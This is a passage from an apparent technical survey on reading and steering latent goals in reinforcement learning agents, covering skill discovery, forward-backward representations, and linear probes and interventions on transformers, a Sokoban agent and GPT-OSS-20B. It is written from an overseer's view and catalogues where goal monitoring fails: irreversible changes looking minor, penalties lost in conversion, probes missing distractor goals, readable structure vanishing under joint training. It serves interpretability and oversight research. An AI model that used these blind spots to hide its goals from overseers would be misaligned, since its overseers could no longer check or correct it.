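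As with H-JEPA's subgoals, a skill vector can't specify what its latent space leaves out. If the latent space contains only floor positions, the ant could walk, hop or roll in response to the same instruction to move east. With more capacity, skills can also specify movement and posture. When Park and colleagues used a discrete set of skills for the cheetah, METRA also found a backflip and a static posture. However, the added capacity gives a reader more to work out about the latent space. CIC, another method in their comparison, used skill vectors with 64 numbers.

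An overseer also can't conclude from a short distance on the map that a change is minor, because the change may be irreversible. The distance between two points is the same in both directions, but the number of steps between two states might not be. Park and colleagues explain that the distance on the map can't exceed the smaller of the two numbers. If a robot can push a vase off a table in two steps but can never put it back, the states before and after are at most two apart on the map. The researchers consider this a minor problem in their own tests, where the robots could undo most movements.

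METRA can turn a desired state $g$ into a skill by computing the direction from the current state:

$$z = \frac{\phi(g) - \phi(s)}{\lVert \phi(g) - \phi(s) \rVert}$$

If the robot is at $(2, 1)$, desired states at $(5, 1)$ and $(50, 1)$ both give the vector $(1, 0)$, so someone who sees only that vector can't tell how far the robot was supposed to go.

### Forward-backward representations: from a reward to a vector and back

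Ahmed Touati and Yann Ollivier introduced forward-backward representations in 2021. Meta Motivo, which researchers at Meta presented in 2025, uses them to control a simulated humanoid. A user can describe a task by writing a reward function, such as one that gives a higher reward for moving forward with raised arms, and the system converts the function into a skill vector without further training.

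It does this with two networks. The backward network $B$ gives each state a short list of features. The forward network $F$ summarises where the agent will go if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows skill $z$. Together they predict how often the agent will visit a state $s'$, with later visits counting for less:

$$M_z(s, a, s') \approx F(s, a, z) \cdot B(s')\, \rho(s')$$

Here $\rho(s')$ is the share of the training data in which the agent was in state $s'$. To find the total reward that an action will bring, one multiplies the predicted visits to each state by its reward $r(s')$ and adds up the results. $F$ is the same in every term, so it can come outside the sum:

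$$\sum_{s'} M_z(s, a, s')\, r(s') \approx F(s, a, z) \cdot \underbrace{\sum_{s'} \rho(s')\, r(s')\, B(s')}_{z}$$

The sum on the right is the skill vector, an average of the states' features weighted by their rewards. The policy is trained to choose the action with the highest $F(s, a, z) \cdot z$, which is the predicted reward.

Suppose a robot has only three states, the corridor, the table and the sofa, and each makes up a third of the data. The table and the sofa are next to each other, and the backward network gives them the same features. A user sets a reward of 6 for being at the table.

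| State | Share of data | Features $B$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 1/3 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Table | 1/3 | (0, 1) | 6 |
| Sofa | 1/3 | (0, 1) | 0 |

Only the table contributes to the average, so the skill vector is $\frac{1}{3} \times 6 \times (0, 1) = (0, 2)$. Suppose the robot can turn left, with $F = (5, 2)$, or right, with $F = (1, 4)$. The scores are $5 \times 0 + 2 \times 2 = 4$ for left and $1 \times 0 + 4 \times 2 = 8$ for right, so the robot turns right.

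A reader who has only the vector can also work backwards. The best-fitting reward that the features can express is

$$r_z(s) = B(s) \cdot C^{-1} z, \qquad C = \sum_s \rho(s)\, B(s) B(s)^\top$$

The matrix $C$ corrects for how often each feature occurs in the data and how features overlap. In the example, the first feature is 1 in a third of the data, the second is 1 in two thirds, and they never occur together. The correction therefore divides the first number in $z$ by 1/3 and the second by 2/3, which turns $(0, 2)$ into $(0, 3)$. The recovered reward is 0 for the corridor and 3 for both the table and the sofa.

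The original reward was 6 for the table and 0 for the sofa. The features cannot separate the two, so the reverse step gives both the average. Other rewards lead to the same vector:

| Original reward (corridor, table, sofa) | Skill vector | Recovered reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 6, 0 | (0, 2) | 0, 3, 3 |
| 0, 0, 6 | (0, 2) | 0, 3, 3 |
| 0, 12, −6 | (0, 2) | 0, 3, 3 |
| 3, 9, 3 | (1, 4) | 3, 6, 6 |

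In the third row, the user wants the robot to stay off the sofa and sets a penalty of 6 for going on it. The conversion loses the penalty, and the recovered reward even shows the sofa as desirable. That reading accurately describes the vector, which no longer contains the penalty, but not what the user wanted. The user could catch the problem by running the reverse step before the robot moves and comparing the result with the reward they wrote. This would be a useful routine check, because the user knows the original reward and doesn't have to interpret a picture.

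Real features would rarely be identical for two states, but the vector is still likely to lose differences in reward between states that the agent can quickly move between. The agent goes on to visit nearly the same states from either one, so training does little to make a short list of features distinguish them. A reward for standing within a centimetre of a table may then become a reward for being near it.

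The last row of the table shows a different ambiguity. Adding 3 to every state's reward in the first row produces a different vector and makes the corridor's recovered reward positive, but it doesn't change which action is better. With the same forward features, left now scores $5 \times 1 + 2 \times 4 = 13$ and right scores $1 \times 1 + 4 \times 4 = 17$, so right is still ahead by 4. Doubling every reward also wouldn't change the robot's choice. A reader should therefore compare the recovered rewards of different states, and not conclude that the robot will seek out the corridor because its reward is positive.

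The reverse step also works on vectors that were not derived from a reward. In Meta Motivo, a user can supply a pose to reach or a movement to imitate, and the system copies or averages the features of those states to form the vector. A manager could also output a vector directly. In each case, an engineer can rank recorded states by $r_z$, as with Director's goal reward. This ranking is more informative than one from DIAYN's classifier because it reflects the quantity that the policy is trained to maximise.

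Even an accurate recovered reward doesn't fully explain Meta Motivo's behaviour, because its training also favours movements that resemble recordings of people. If two ways of crossing a room earn the same reward, the humanoid may use the more natural one, and it can even accept a lower reward to move more naturally. Errors in the forward network can also make it choose a worse action. The recovered reward shows which states have high reward under the vector, but someone still has to run the policy to see how well it reaches them.

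### Choosing what skills can mean before training

Designers can make skills easier to read by limiting how they can differ. In one experiment, Eysenbach and colleagues let DIAYN's classifier see only the ant's centre of mass. The skills then had to differ in where the ant went, and a manager that used them performed better at visiting a series of waypoints. However, this approach required the designers to know beforehand which part of the state mattered.

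Rho and colleagues let the user specify this in words. Their method, LGSD, keeps METRA's reward but changes how far the encoder can move at each step. A simple program first writes the state as a sentence. A language model then receives this sentence with the user's prompt and describes the state, and a second model turns the description into a vector. The distance $d_{\text{lang}}$ between two states depends on the angle between their description vectors, and the encoder must satisfy

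$$\lVert \phi(s') - \phi(s) \rVert \leq d_{\text{lang}}(s, s')$$

If a step doesn't change the description, the distance is 0, so $\phi$ can't change and the agent gets no reward. Under the prompt used for a robot arm, the description was supposed to give the distance between the arm and an object until the object moved, and then how far the object had moved. Waving the arm around after touching the object would therefore earn no reward unless the object moved too.

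Rho and colleagues tested whether prompts could confine the skills by training an ant with four prompts, each meant to keep it in the northern, southern, eastern or western half of a plane. They sampled 150 skill vectors for each prompt, and the plotted paths stayed mostly in the intended half. The robot arm also pushed its object into the intended areas, but its skills did not cover them fully.

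"Language Guided Skill Discovery" compares its method, LGSD, with five others, using 200 skills sampled from each. LGSD's skills moved the object 0.5 m on average, five times as far as those of the next best method, while neither DIAYN nor DADS learned to move it. The prompt directed LGSD towards the object, whereas the other methods had to treat every part of the state alike, so the result partly measures the value of that hint.

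LGSD also trains a network that converts a sentence into a skill vector. Given descriptions such as "The object is located at [0.3, 0.2]", the arm moved the object to six different targets. Translating existing latent goals into words is a separate problem. A reader can learn from the prompt in advance what kinds of difference the skills can express, but the prompt restricts only what earns reward. An ant that crosses into the wrong half earns no reward there, but the formula doesn't penalize it for crossing.

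*Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2026) introduces SRSD, a method that uses human labels during training. A person assigns short pieces of behaviour to categories such as "running", or marks them as irrelevant. A network learns to predict these labels, and the agent earns reward when its behaviour fits the category assigned to its skill. One part of the skill vector is reserved for the category, with one position per category. If the second position stands for "backflip", a 1 there means that training rewarded this skill for backflips. The rest of the vector selects among different ways of doing a backflip.

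Most experiments used 1,400 labels from a simulated person, whose judgements came from the benchmark's reward functions. Across 16 tasks with four simulated robots, SRSD was more likely than each of the alternatives to do better after further training. With only 40 labels and no further training, it still did better than ComSD, a method that uses no human feedback.

Hussonnois and colleagues also compared labels with preferences, where a person picks the better of two clips. A dot had to learn to reach different sectors of a circular room, and the number of sectors ranged from 2 to 16. With four or more sectors, the skills learned from preferences covered them much less well, while SRSD still covered them fairly evenly. A label can identify any category, but a comparison is useful only if the clips are relevant to the category in question, which becomes less likely as the number of categories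 grows.

The evidence from real people is limited. The researchers themselves gave 400 labels for a version of the room with four sectors, which took about 20 minutes. The skills learned from these labels were similar to those learned from simulated labels. But the researchers knew the task, and each query showed the dot's path as a still image. Judging whether a path lies in a sector is much easier than judging whether a robot moves safely.

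SRSD chooses which clips to show so that rare categories get enough labels. With random clips, only 2% of the labels for Hopper and 15% for a four-legged robot fell into a relevant category. Only a handful of benchmark tasks counted as relevant, so the other behaviours may still have been useful. Even so, the figures suggest that unguided skill discovery often varies behaviour in ways that a user didn't ask for.

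DUSDi, a method for learning disentangled skills that Jiaheng Hu and colleagues described in 2024, divides the vector in another way. It rewards the policy when each part of the vector influences one part of the state, and discourages influence on the others. One part might control where a robot goes and another what its gripper does. If a vector had three parts with five options each, a reader could learn the 15 options separately instead of watching all 125 combinations. Testing the parts separately is enough only if they are independent. A robot may walk differently when it carries a heavy object, and a reader who tested walking and gripping separately would miss that.

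### What a few rollouts can establish

A rollout is one run of the policy with a given skill vector. Suppose an engineer runs a skill ten times and the robot walks east without falling every time. This shows that the skill can make the robot walk east from that starting point, but it is weaker evidence that the skill is reliable, because a skill that fails in 26% of runs would still succeed in all ten about 5% of the time. More runs would give a better estimate of the failure rate, but only under the conditions tested.

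Several labels can also fit the same runs. If the robot always starts in the middle of the floor and the eastern part is blue, it may be walking east, heading for the blue area, or getting away from the middle. More runs from the middle would not separate these possibilities, but a few from the far side of the blue area could, because a robot heading for blue would turn back west.

In *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL*, Park, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested a METRA agent that had always started at position $(0, 0)$ during training. When they moved the starting point, the same skill vectors produced different and inconsistent paths. They attribute this to the policy's access to its absolute position, which lets it learn movements that work only in certain places. A reader who interpreted $\phi$ correctly would still know which direction the vector specified,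 but would be wrong about where the agent went.

They address this by giving the policy an encoding that leaves out the information already in $\phi$, which is mostly position in these tasks. The policy then has to walk in much the same way wherever it is. With this and other changes, their agent reached more of its surroundings than earlier methods did in every environment they tested, including those with simulated dogs and fish, where the other methods learned no meaningful skills. These results measure how much of an environment the skills reach, so they don't directly show that each skill keeps its meaning in a new place.

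The same researchers found that the path a skill vector produces also changes during training, so the replay buffer could hold several different behaviours under the same vector. They therefore assign each recorded episode a new vector, based on the direction it moved on the current map. If $\phi$ changed from $(1, 1)$ to $(4, 5)$, the movement was $(3, 4)$, and scaling it to length 1 gives the new vector $(0.6, 0.8)$. This helps the agent learn from old data, and an overseer could use the same calculation to find which vector a past episode would get now. But a label based on old rollouts may be wrong for an agent that has continued to train.

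Combining skills puts even a fixed policy in new situations. During practice, each DIAYN skill runs for a whole episode, but the manager for the ant switches skills every 100 steps. A skill can therefore start wherever the last one ended, perhaps with the ant on its back after a flip. Videos that start with the ant upright don't show what the skill will do from that position. An engineer could record the states in which the manager switches skills and start new rollouts from a sample of them.

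With METRA or a forward-backward representation, the engineer can predict the result before each of these runs. METRA's map gives the direction the ant should move, and the reward recovered from a forward-backward representation gives the states it should prefer. If the predictions hold from many starting states, the engineer has some reason to trust them in others. If the ant goes somewhere else, the engineer can check whether the encoder has misplaced the new state or the policy has failed to follow the vector. With DIAYN's formula, the engineer can predict only that the classifier will recognise the skill, so a label such as "walks east" is supported only by the runs it came from.

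## Subgoals found inside a sequence model by probing

Director, H-JEPA and METRA all have a built-in goal input, so a person who wants to read a goal knows which vector to examine. A single network that learned by imitation has no such input, even if it pursues one subgoal after another. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) looked for subgoals inside such networks, which had learned only to predict what an agent would do and see next.

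### Predicting an agent whose goal is hidden

The networks learned from recordings of expert agents in two simulated environments. In the first, an agent moves one square at a time on a 7-by-7 grid with eight coloured squares and four walls, and has to step on certain colours in a set order. The task resembles Visual Pin Pad, which Director solved. In the second, a four-legged ant has to do the same on a floor with four coloured areas, and the agent controls the torques in its joints. The colours and walls change places every episode, and stepping on a wrong colour ends the episode.

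A recording contains what the expert saw and did, but not which colours it was supposed to visit. For the grid, Kobayashi and colleagues used a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. For the ant, they used a recurrent network. Both learned by minimising

$$-\ln p(a_t \mid o_{1:t}) - \lambda \ln p(o_{t+1} \mid o_{1:t})$$

where $a_t$ is the expert's next action, $o_{1:t}$ are the observations so far, and $\lambda$ sets the weight on predicting the next observation. A network can predict the next move better if it has worked out that the expert is heading for blue, so training favours networks that infer the destination.

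To see whether the transformer did this, Kobayashi and colleagues probed its residual stream, a vector of 256 numbers that passes through the network and to which every layer adds something. They trained a linear probe at each of the six layers. Such a probe multiplies the vector $e$ by a matrix of learned weights $W$ to get one score per subgoal, then converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p(g \mid e) = \mathrm{softmax}(We)_g$$

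A linear probe can only weight and add the numbers it receives, so it is unlikely to work out the subgoal by itself. H-JEPA's probes predicted properties that a simulator records, such as the ant's position. Here, the labels were the experts' subgoals, which the researchers knew because they had assigned them.

The grid has four subgoals, each a pair of colours to visit in order, so guessing would be right about 25% of the time. The probes were right about 30% of the time in the early layers and about 50% from the middle layers onwards. The probability the probes gave to the correct subgoal rose as the expert moved along its route. Some of the remaining error is probably unavoidable, since the first few steps towards red may also lead towards green.

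The probe reads an estimate of another agent's goal. When the network's predictions control the ant, this estimate could determine where the ant goes, or it could be a by-product that the rest of the network doesn't use. An intervention can distinguish these two possibilities.

### Where to read and where to steer

Kobayashi and colleagues intervened by inserting a matrix $U$ between two layers, which changes the residual stream as follows:

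$$e \leftarrow e + Ue$$

The researchers trained one matrix for each subgoal, using the true labels and leaving the original network unchanged. Then, as the network acted, they switched on the matrices in the order the task required.

The test sequences were longer than any in the recordings, with six pairs of colours instead of three on the grid and four colours instead of three for the ant. They also contained only transitions that the experts had never made. If experts had gone from blue to red but never from blue to green, the test would require going from blue to green. The networks completed these sequences at a high rate. The matrices therefore controlled the subgoal, and people could combine them in new ways.

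Replacing the subgoal worked best near the middle of the network, although the probes could read it from the middle to the end. Kobayashi and colleagues attribute this to the several layers the network needs to turn a subgoal into a move. Suppose the vector represents "blue" at the halfway point, and the later layers combine this with the positions of the walls to get "move left". A probe may still find "blue" at the last layer, but replacing it with "red" there doesn't change the move, because the vector already contains it.

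An overseer who detects an unwanted subgoal near the output would therefore have to change it at an earlier layer. It may also be safer to read subgoals from the middle layers. In the main analysis, the probes were most accurate near the output, but in networks trained for more than 100,000 steps, their accuracy fell again in the last layer.

### A second network that finds the subgoals

To get the matrices, someone had to list the subgoals and label every step of the recordings. Kobayashi and colleagues removed this requirement by adding a metacontroller, a second network that reads the base network's residual stream and generates the matrices. The base network stays fixed.

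The metacontroller has three main parts. An encoder proposes a steering code $\tilde{z}_t$, a latent vector of eight numbers. A switching unit outputs a number $\beta_t$ between 0 and 1, which determines how much of the proposal replaces the current code:

$$z_t = \beta_t \tilde{z}_t + (1 - \beta_t) z_{t-1}$$

A decoder then turns $z_t$ into a matrix that acts on the residual stream. For example, suppose a code has only two numbers, the current code is $(1, 0)$, and the proposal is $(0, 1)$. If $\beta_t$ is 0.02, the new code is $(0.98, 0.02)$ and the agent continues much as before. If $\beta_t$ is 0.97, the new code is $(0.03, 0.97)$ and the agent switches to something else.

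During training, the encoder sees the whole recording, including what the expert does later. Without this, it could not tell at the first step whether the expert was going to red or green. But an encoder that sees the future could also pass on every upcoming move, and the codes would then contain no subgoals at all. The training loss prevents this by charging for information:

$$-\ln p(a_t \mid o_{1:t}, z_{1:t}) + \alpha\, \mathrm{KL}\left[\mathcal{N}(\mu_t, \Sigma_t)\,\Vert\, \mathcal{N}(0, I)\right]$$

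Here $\mu_t$ and $\Sigma_t$ are the mean and spread of the encoder's proposals. As in RIG's image model, the KL term keeps the proposals close to a bell curve around zero. The metacontroller can send less information by sending the destination once and letting the base network compute the steps.

After training, $\beta_t$ stayed near 0 most of the time and jumped to nearly 1 when the expert moved on to its next subgoal, although no term in the loss rewards rare switches. Kobayashi and colleagues call the match between these jumps and the true subgoal changes "essentially perfect", and support this mainly with example recordings and switching patterns checked by hand. The metacontroller needed recordings of nearly optimal behaviour to find the subgoals, although the base network came to represent them even when the experts sometimes moved at random.

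The timing of a switch shows when the subgoal changes but not what the new one is. To find out what individual codes meant, the researchers let the ant act on random codes. When it reached a coloured area, they labelled the active code after that area, such as "go to blue". They then applied the code in other layouts, when the ant might already be walking somewhere else.

The ant reached the labelled colour in 36% of these runs, compared with 23% without the intervention. In another test, the researchers applied the code for a colour that the experts had never visited directly after the previous one, and the success rate rose from 10% to 24%. The codes kept some of their meaning in new situations, but the ant still missed the labelled colour in most runs. This may be partly due to how the researchers collected the codes, since the ant can walk into a blue area by accident while acting on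 a code that means something else.

### Choosing codes by trial and error

Kobayashi and colleagues then trained a policy to choose the codes, a method they call internal reinforcement learning. The policy replaces the encoder, uses only past information, and picks a new code whenever the switching unit signals a change. The agent receives a single reward only if it completes the whole sequence.

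The usual way to improve such a network is to vary its individual outputs and reinforce those that lead to reward. In a language model, these outputs are tokens (pieces of words), while here they are single moves or torques. The base network had only about a one-in-a-million chance of completing a test sequence this way. It reproduced routes from the recordings and did not try new orders of subgoals, so it almost never received a reward to learn from. If each code instead led reliably to one of the grid's four subgoals, there would be only $4^6 = 4{,}096$ possible sequences of six.

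Internal reinforcement learning reached a high success rate in both environments, while none of the alternatives learned the task within a million episodes. One alternative, which picked a new code at every step, succeeded fairly often at first but did not improve, probably because a single reward at the end gives little information about which of several hundred choices helped. The ant's success rates are relative to the experts, which completed only 70% of the test episodes.

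This success shows that some codes are more reliable than the ones the researchers labelled. A code that worked 36% of the time would get the ant through four colours in fewer than 2% of attempts. But the success doesn't show that one code means "blue" in every layout, because the policy observes the current situation before choosing a code and might use different codes for blue in different layouts.

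The decoder and the base network stay fixed while the policy learns, so a given code changes the residual stream the same way before and after training. An overseer could catalogue codes in advance and look up the ones the policy chooses. The catalogue would be incomplete if the policy learned to use codes that random sampling rarely produces.

### What joint training removed

Kobayashi and colleagues also trained the base network and the metacontroller together. On the grid, both started from scratch. For the ant, the base network started with its previously trained weights, which could still change. The joint system still minimised its loss, but for most values of $\alpha$ it switched once at the start of each episode and kept the same code until the end.

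A plausible explanation is that the base network adapted to codes that stand for an entire sequence of colours. The recordings contain only 16 different sequences for each environment, so one code per sequence would be enough to predict them. When the base network is fixed, it can't adapt to such codes, so the metacontroller has to use the subgoals that the network already represents.

With the fixed network, the results also changed sharply at one level of information. Allowing slightly more information at that point made the switches start matching the subgoals and greatly improved the predictions. The jointly trained system showed no such change. This comparison used one randomly chosen base network per environment and ten training runs at each setting.

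An overseer can't tell from a low training loss that the codes still correspond to separate subgoals. In this case, the system also could no longer learn the new sequences, so someone would have noticed the problem. The experiment doesn't show whether an agent could lose the readable structure and still do well, which would be harder to notice.

### Labels for goals that nobody assigned

The probes needed true subgoal labels, which nobody has for goals that an agent invents itself. The metacontroller can find the switches between subgoals without labels, but someone still has to work out what its codes mean.

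One solution is to take the labels from what the agent does later. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) does this with an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a figure pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. The figure can't pull boxes, so a bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent is a three-layer recurrent network that runs three rounds of computation before every move. It has no world model and no separate input for plans or goals.

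For each square, a probe predicts the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, or that the agent will never push a box off it again. A second probe predicts the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square. Bush and colleagues labelled each recorded position by looking at the rest of the episode. The predictions for all 64 squares form a map of arrows that usually connect boxes to targets.

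The map can show plans that never occurred in the probe's training data, because each square gets one of five labels and these combine into an enormous number of routes. The probes also produced sensible plans in puzzles with extra boxes and targets. Such a map would help with an agent that keeps inventing new goals, as long as those goals are about moving things around on the grid. If a goal were of another kind, such as delaying the end of the episode, the arrows could show only its effect on movement.

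Labels from later behaviour also record what happened rather than what the agent was trying to do. If it planned to push a box to the left but got stuck on the way, the label would be "never". This matters little for a competent player, whose plans usually work, but a probe trained on an agent that often fails would learn to predict the failures.

### Making sure the probe is not solving the puzzle

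A Sokoban position contains all the information needed to solve the puzzle, so a powerful enough probe could learn to solve puzzles itself. Its accurate arrows would then not be evidence of the agent's plan. Bush and colleagues guarded against this by using very small probes. The main version has 160 adjustable weights and receives only the 32 numbers that the agent stores for one square.

The researchers also trained the same kind of probe on the raw position, as a baseline, instead of on the agent's internal vectors. The probes on the internal vectors did far better, so the network must have already done some computation that those probes did not have to do. Adding the eight neighbouring squares to each probe's input improved the baseline significantly but hardly changed the results for the internal vectors, so the agent evidently stores the plan for a square at that square.

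Most squares have the label "never", so a probe could get high accuracy by always predicting it. The researchers therefore used a score that weights the five labels equally. With five extra time steps before the first move, this score rose with each round of computation. In individual puzzles, the arrows first traced a short route that turned out to be blocked, then a longer one that worked.

To test whether the agent uses these plans, Bush and colleagues built puzzles with a short and a long route for either the figure or a box. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. As a control, they did the same with vectors of similar length from untrained probes. The table gives the percentage of puzzles the agent solved by the long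 route.

| Layer | Figure's route, trained probe | Figure's route, untrained probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

In the control, vectors from untrained probes also produced the long route in a fair number of puzzles, and the results differed widely from one such probe to another. Without this comparison, the 56.2% for boxes at the first layer might make the intervention seem more specific than it was. The 200 puzzles of each type are also rotations and reflections of 25 designs, so they vary less than 200 separately designed puzzles would.

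The researchers had to suppress the short route again at every step. The network continually updates its plan, so an overseer who blocks part of a plan once can't assume that part will stay blocked.

### A language model with its goal in the prompt

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied probes to GPT-OSS-20B, a much larger network that was not trained specifically for navigation. They gave the language model a grid as text, with the model's position marked A and the goal marked G, and asked for one move at a time. The model writes out its reasoning before each move, and the researchers recorded its internal vectors just before and just after this reasoning.

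To reconstruct the grid from these vectors, a trained probe takes a vector and the coordinates of a square, and predicts whether the square is a wall, open, the agent or the goal. On 11-by-11 grids, a linear probe was right for 39.1% of squares and a small neural network for 75.7%. The reconstruction tends to mark several neighbouring squares as the goal, but even on 15-by-15 grids, the square rated most likely to be the goal was on average less than two steps from the true one.

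Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model stores the grid in a non-linear form, but a linear probe could do badly on their test even if the vector contained the goal's coordinates in a simple form. To decide whether the square at (3, 7) is the goal, a probe has to compare those coordinates with the ones in the vector. A linear probe can't compare them directly, because it calculates the score for each label by adding up separate contributions from the vector and from the queried coordinates. Estimating the distance between the agent and the goal requires no such comparison, and for that task linear probes did about as well as non-linear ones on one of the two error measures.

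Finding the goal's position inside this model also doesn't show that the model is trying to reach it. The G is in the prompt, and the model could represent its position even if it were told to avoid it. Arghal and colleagues therefore checked whether the model's moves were optimal on the reconstructed grid. On average, 82.5% were. Of the moves that were mistakes on the true grid, 57.9% were optimal on the reconstructed one, which suggests that many mistakes come from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than the lack of a goal.

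This evidence is weaker than it looks. The model's moves agreed with the true grid about 87% of the time, averaged over grid sizes, which is more often than they agreed with the reconstruction. An observer would therefore have predicted the model's behaviour better from the true grid than from the probe. Two of the four moves are often optimal on an open grid, and some of the model's mistakes would match a slightly wrong reconstruction by chance. The researchers suggest that picking a single square each for the agent and the goal discards the uncertainty in the reconstruction. Agreement rises when they allow several candidate squares, but this also makes more moves count as optimal.

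A separate set of probes was trained to predict the next ten moves. After the reasoning, the best version got the first move right 66.5% of the time, compared with 41.5% before it and 25% for guessing. But vectors from before the reasoning were better for predicting the first five moves together, with 7.3% correct compared with about 0.1% for guessing. The accuracy of the reconstructed grid also fell from 75% before the reasoning to 60% after it. For an overseer, the vectors are apparently more useful before the reasoning for finding the destination and after it for finding the next move.

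These probes were larger than the ones for Sokoban, so they might have computed a route themselves. Arghal and colleagues checked this by comparing three sizes. If the probes were computing the route, one would expect the largest to do consistently better, and it did not. This is somewhat reassuring, though a large probe may also do worse because 3,000 training examples are too few for it.

The same study shows a risk of probing only for the assigned goal. In some grids, the researchers placed a key but no door, so the key had no use. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards it. The probes for the grid had no category for keys. An overseer relying on them would have seen the goal marked roughly where it should be, but no sign of what was drawing the model off its route.

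### A readable vector may not be a useful lever

Arghal and colleagues also tried to change the model's moves. They took a grid, moved the agent or the goal so that a different move became optimal, and copied the model's internal vectors from one version to the other. Copying them at a single layer never changed the predicted move in 456 attempts, even where the probes worked, but copying them at all layers always changed it. When both versions required the same move, copying left the prediction unchanged in all 144 cases, so the procedure did not simply disrupt the model.

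In the Sokoban agent, by contrast, interventions worked at every layer and best at the last one. Its vectors carry over to the next round of computation, so a change at the last layer can still affect what the network does afterwards. The advice to steer in the middle layers applies to the networks of Kobayashi and colleagues and perhaps to similar ones, but an overseer has to work out where to intervene for each architecture separately. A large language model may not have a single best place to intervene.

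Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, make the distinction precise for models that control robots from camera images and verbal instructions. Their probe has to predict a physical quantity, such as the height of a cup, after the robot carries out a candidate sequence of actions $u$:

$$\psi(F_u(x)) = \lambda(x) \cdot \gamma_\psi(u)$$

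Here $x$ is the physical state, $F_u(x)$ is the state after the actions, $\psi$ is the quantity of interest and $\lambda(x)$ is the model's internal vector. The weights $\gamma_\psi(u)$ depend on the actions, because the same vector leads to a different height when the robot lifts the cup than when it lets go. Steering has a separate definition, under which a direction in the internal space steers the quantity if moving the vector further along it never lowers the expected result.

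A model can satisfy the first definition without the second, since the equation doesn't mention how the model chooses its actions. Jeong and colleagues show that the two go together if the policy has a particular mathematical form. They also report that linear probes and linear steering both performed well compared with more flexible methods in an existing robot model. For any other model, an overseer would have to test both the probes and the steering.

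### Many networks, one goal

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), Rajcic and Søgaard argue that probes can't detect goals in the way these studies assume. Their main reason is multiple realisability, the idea that very different internal mechanisms can produce the same goal. Two mice with different brains may both want cheese, and two networks may pursue the same subgoal with different internal vectors. A probe built to detect one mechanism would then miss the others.

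Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two simple tasks. Both tasks involved separating two clusters of points, but the clusters were in different places. They then used linear and non-linear classifiers to predict from each network's weights which task it had learned. Both kinds of classifier performed at chance. They conclude that networks do not encode goals directly.

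The result supports a narrower claim, because the information could still be in the weights. Renumbering a network's internal units doesn't change what it computes, but it makes the list of weights look completely different. A classifier that reads the list from top to bottom has to learn that all these versions are equivalent, and 1,000 examples may not be enough. In a linear network, multiplying the layers' weights together gives the single rule by which it separates points, and this rule might well have revealed the task. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the type of classifier may have contributed to the failure, but they think multiple realisability is the deeper cause.

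Probing in the other studies is also an easier problem. Each probe reads the activity of one running network and is trained on labelled examples from that network, so it doesn't matter whether other networks represent the same things differently. Kobayashi and colleagues trained ten base networks per environment from different starting points and gave each its own metacontrollers, so nothing required two networks to represent "blue" in the same way. The Sokoban interventions are even stronger evidence against the claim that goals leave no readable trace inside a network, because vectors taken from the probes changed the agent's route as predicted.

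Other parts of the objection do apply to these probes. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that a system may contain several mechanisms for the same goal. A probe could learn to detect one of them and miss cases where another is active. Changing one mechanism might also have no effect because the others compensate. The failed single-layer interventions in GPT-OSS-20B are consistent with this, although they could also mean that the relevant information is spread across layers without being duplicated.

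They also ask how to distinguish a goal from a slightly different one. A mouse that heads for a piece of cheese may want this piece, any cheese, or something yellow. The same doubt applies to the label "go to blue". Because the colours move between episodes, a code that works in new layouts can't simply stand for a location. But if blue areas always had another feature, such as a raised edge, neither the probe nor the intervention would show which feature the network had learned. Researchers would have to separate the two features and see which one the agent follows.

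Rajcic and Søgaard would rather study goals by observing agents in realistic simulations, but they accept that measures of goals can be useful in practice if their assumptions are clear. Every probe described here relies on the assumption that the network no longer changes. If the agent keeps training, a probe can go out of date, just as a skill vector's label can, and an overseer would have to retrain the probe with new labels. Retraining might not be enough, because Kobayashi and colleagues observed the decline in the last layer even with probes trained afresh for each version of the network.

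## A goal-reaching agent that heads for whatever resembles its goal

Most of the methods described so far are ways to work out what a latent vector stands for. In contrastive goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, a person can choose the goal state, such as a block lying in the left-hand bin, and the agent encodes it as a vector. The person doesn't need to decode the vector to know the goal, but the agent may still go to a different state.

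### Learning which states lead where

*Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) trains two encoders on an agent's recorded episodes. One turns a state and an action into a vector $\phi(s, a)$, and the other turns a possible future state into a vector $\psi(s_f)$. Training raises the inner product of the two vectors when $s_f$ tends to come after action $a$ in state $s$, and lowers it otherwise.

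One version of the training works like a multiple-choice test. It takes $N$ recorded moments and picks a later state from the same episode for each, about 100 steps ahead on average with a discount factor of 0.99. For every later state, the encoders have to identify the moment it followed:

$$\max_{\phi, \psi} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp\left(\phi(s_i, a_i) \cdot \psi(s_f^{(i)})\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp\left(\phi(s_j, a_j) \cdot \psi(s_f^{(i)})\right)}$$

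If the encoders learn this perfectly, their product measures how much an action changes the chance of reaching a state, up to a constant that doesn't affect the choice of action:

$$\phi(s, a) \cdot \psi(s_f) = \log \frac{p(s_f \mid s, a)}{p(s_f)}$$

Here $p(s_f \mid s, a)$ is the probability that the agent is at $s_f$ later, with sooner visits weighted more heavily, and $p(s_f)$ is how common $s_f$ is among later states in general. If turning left makes the agent four times as likely as usual to end up at a table, the product is $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. The forward and backward networks in Meta Motivo estimate roughly the same ratio, without the logarithm.

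To reach a goal $g$, the policy learns to choose actions that make the product with the goal's vector large:

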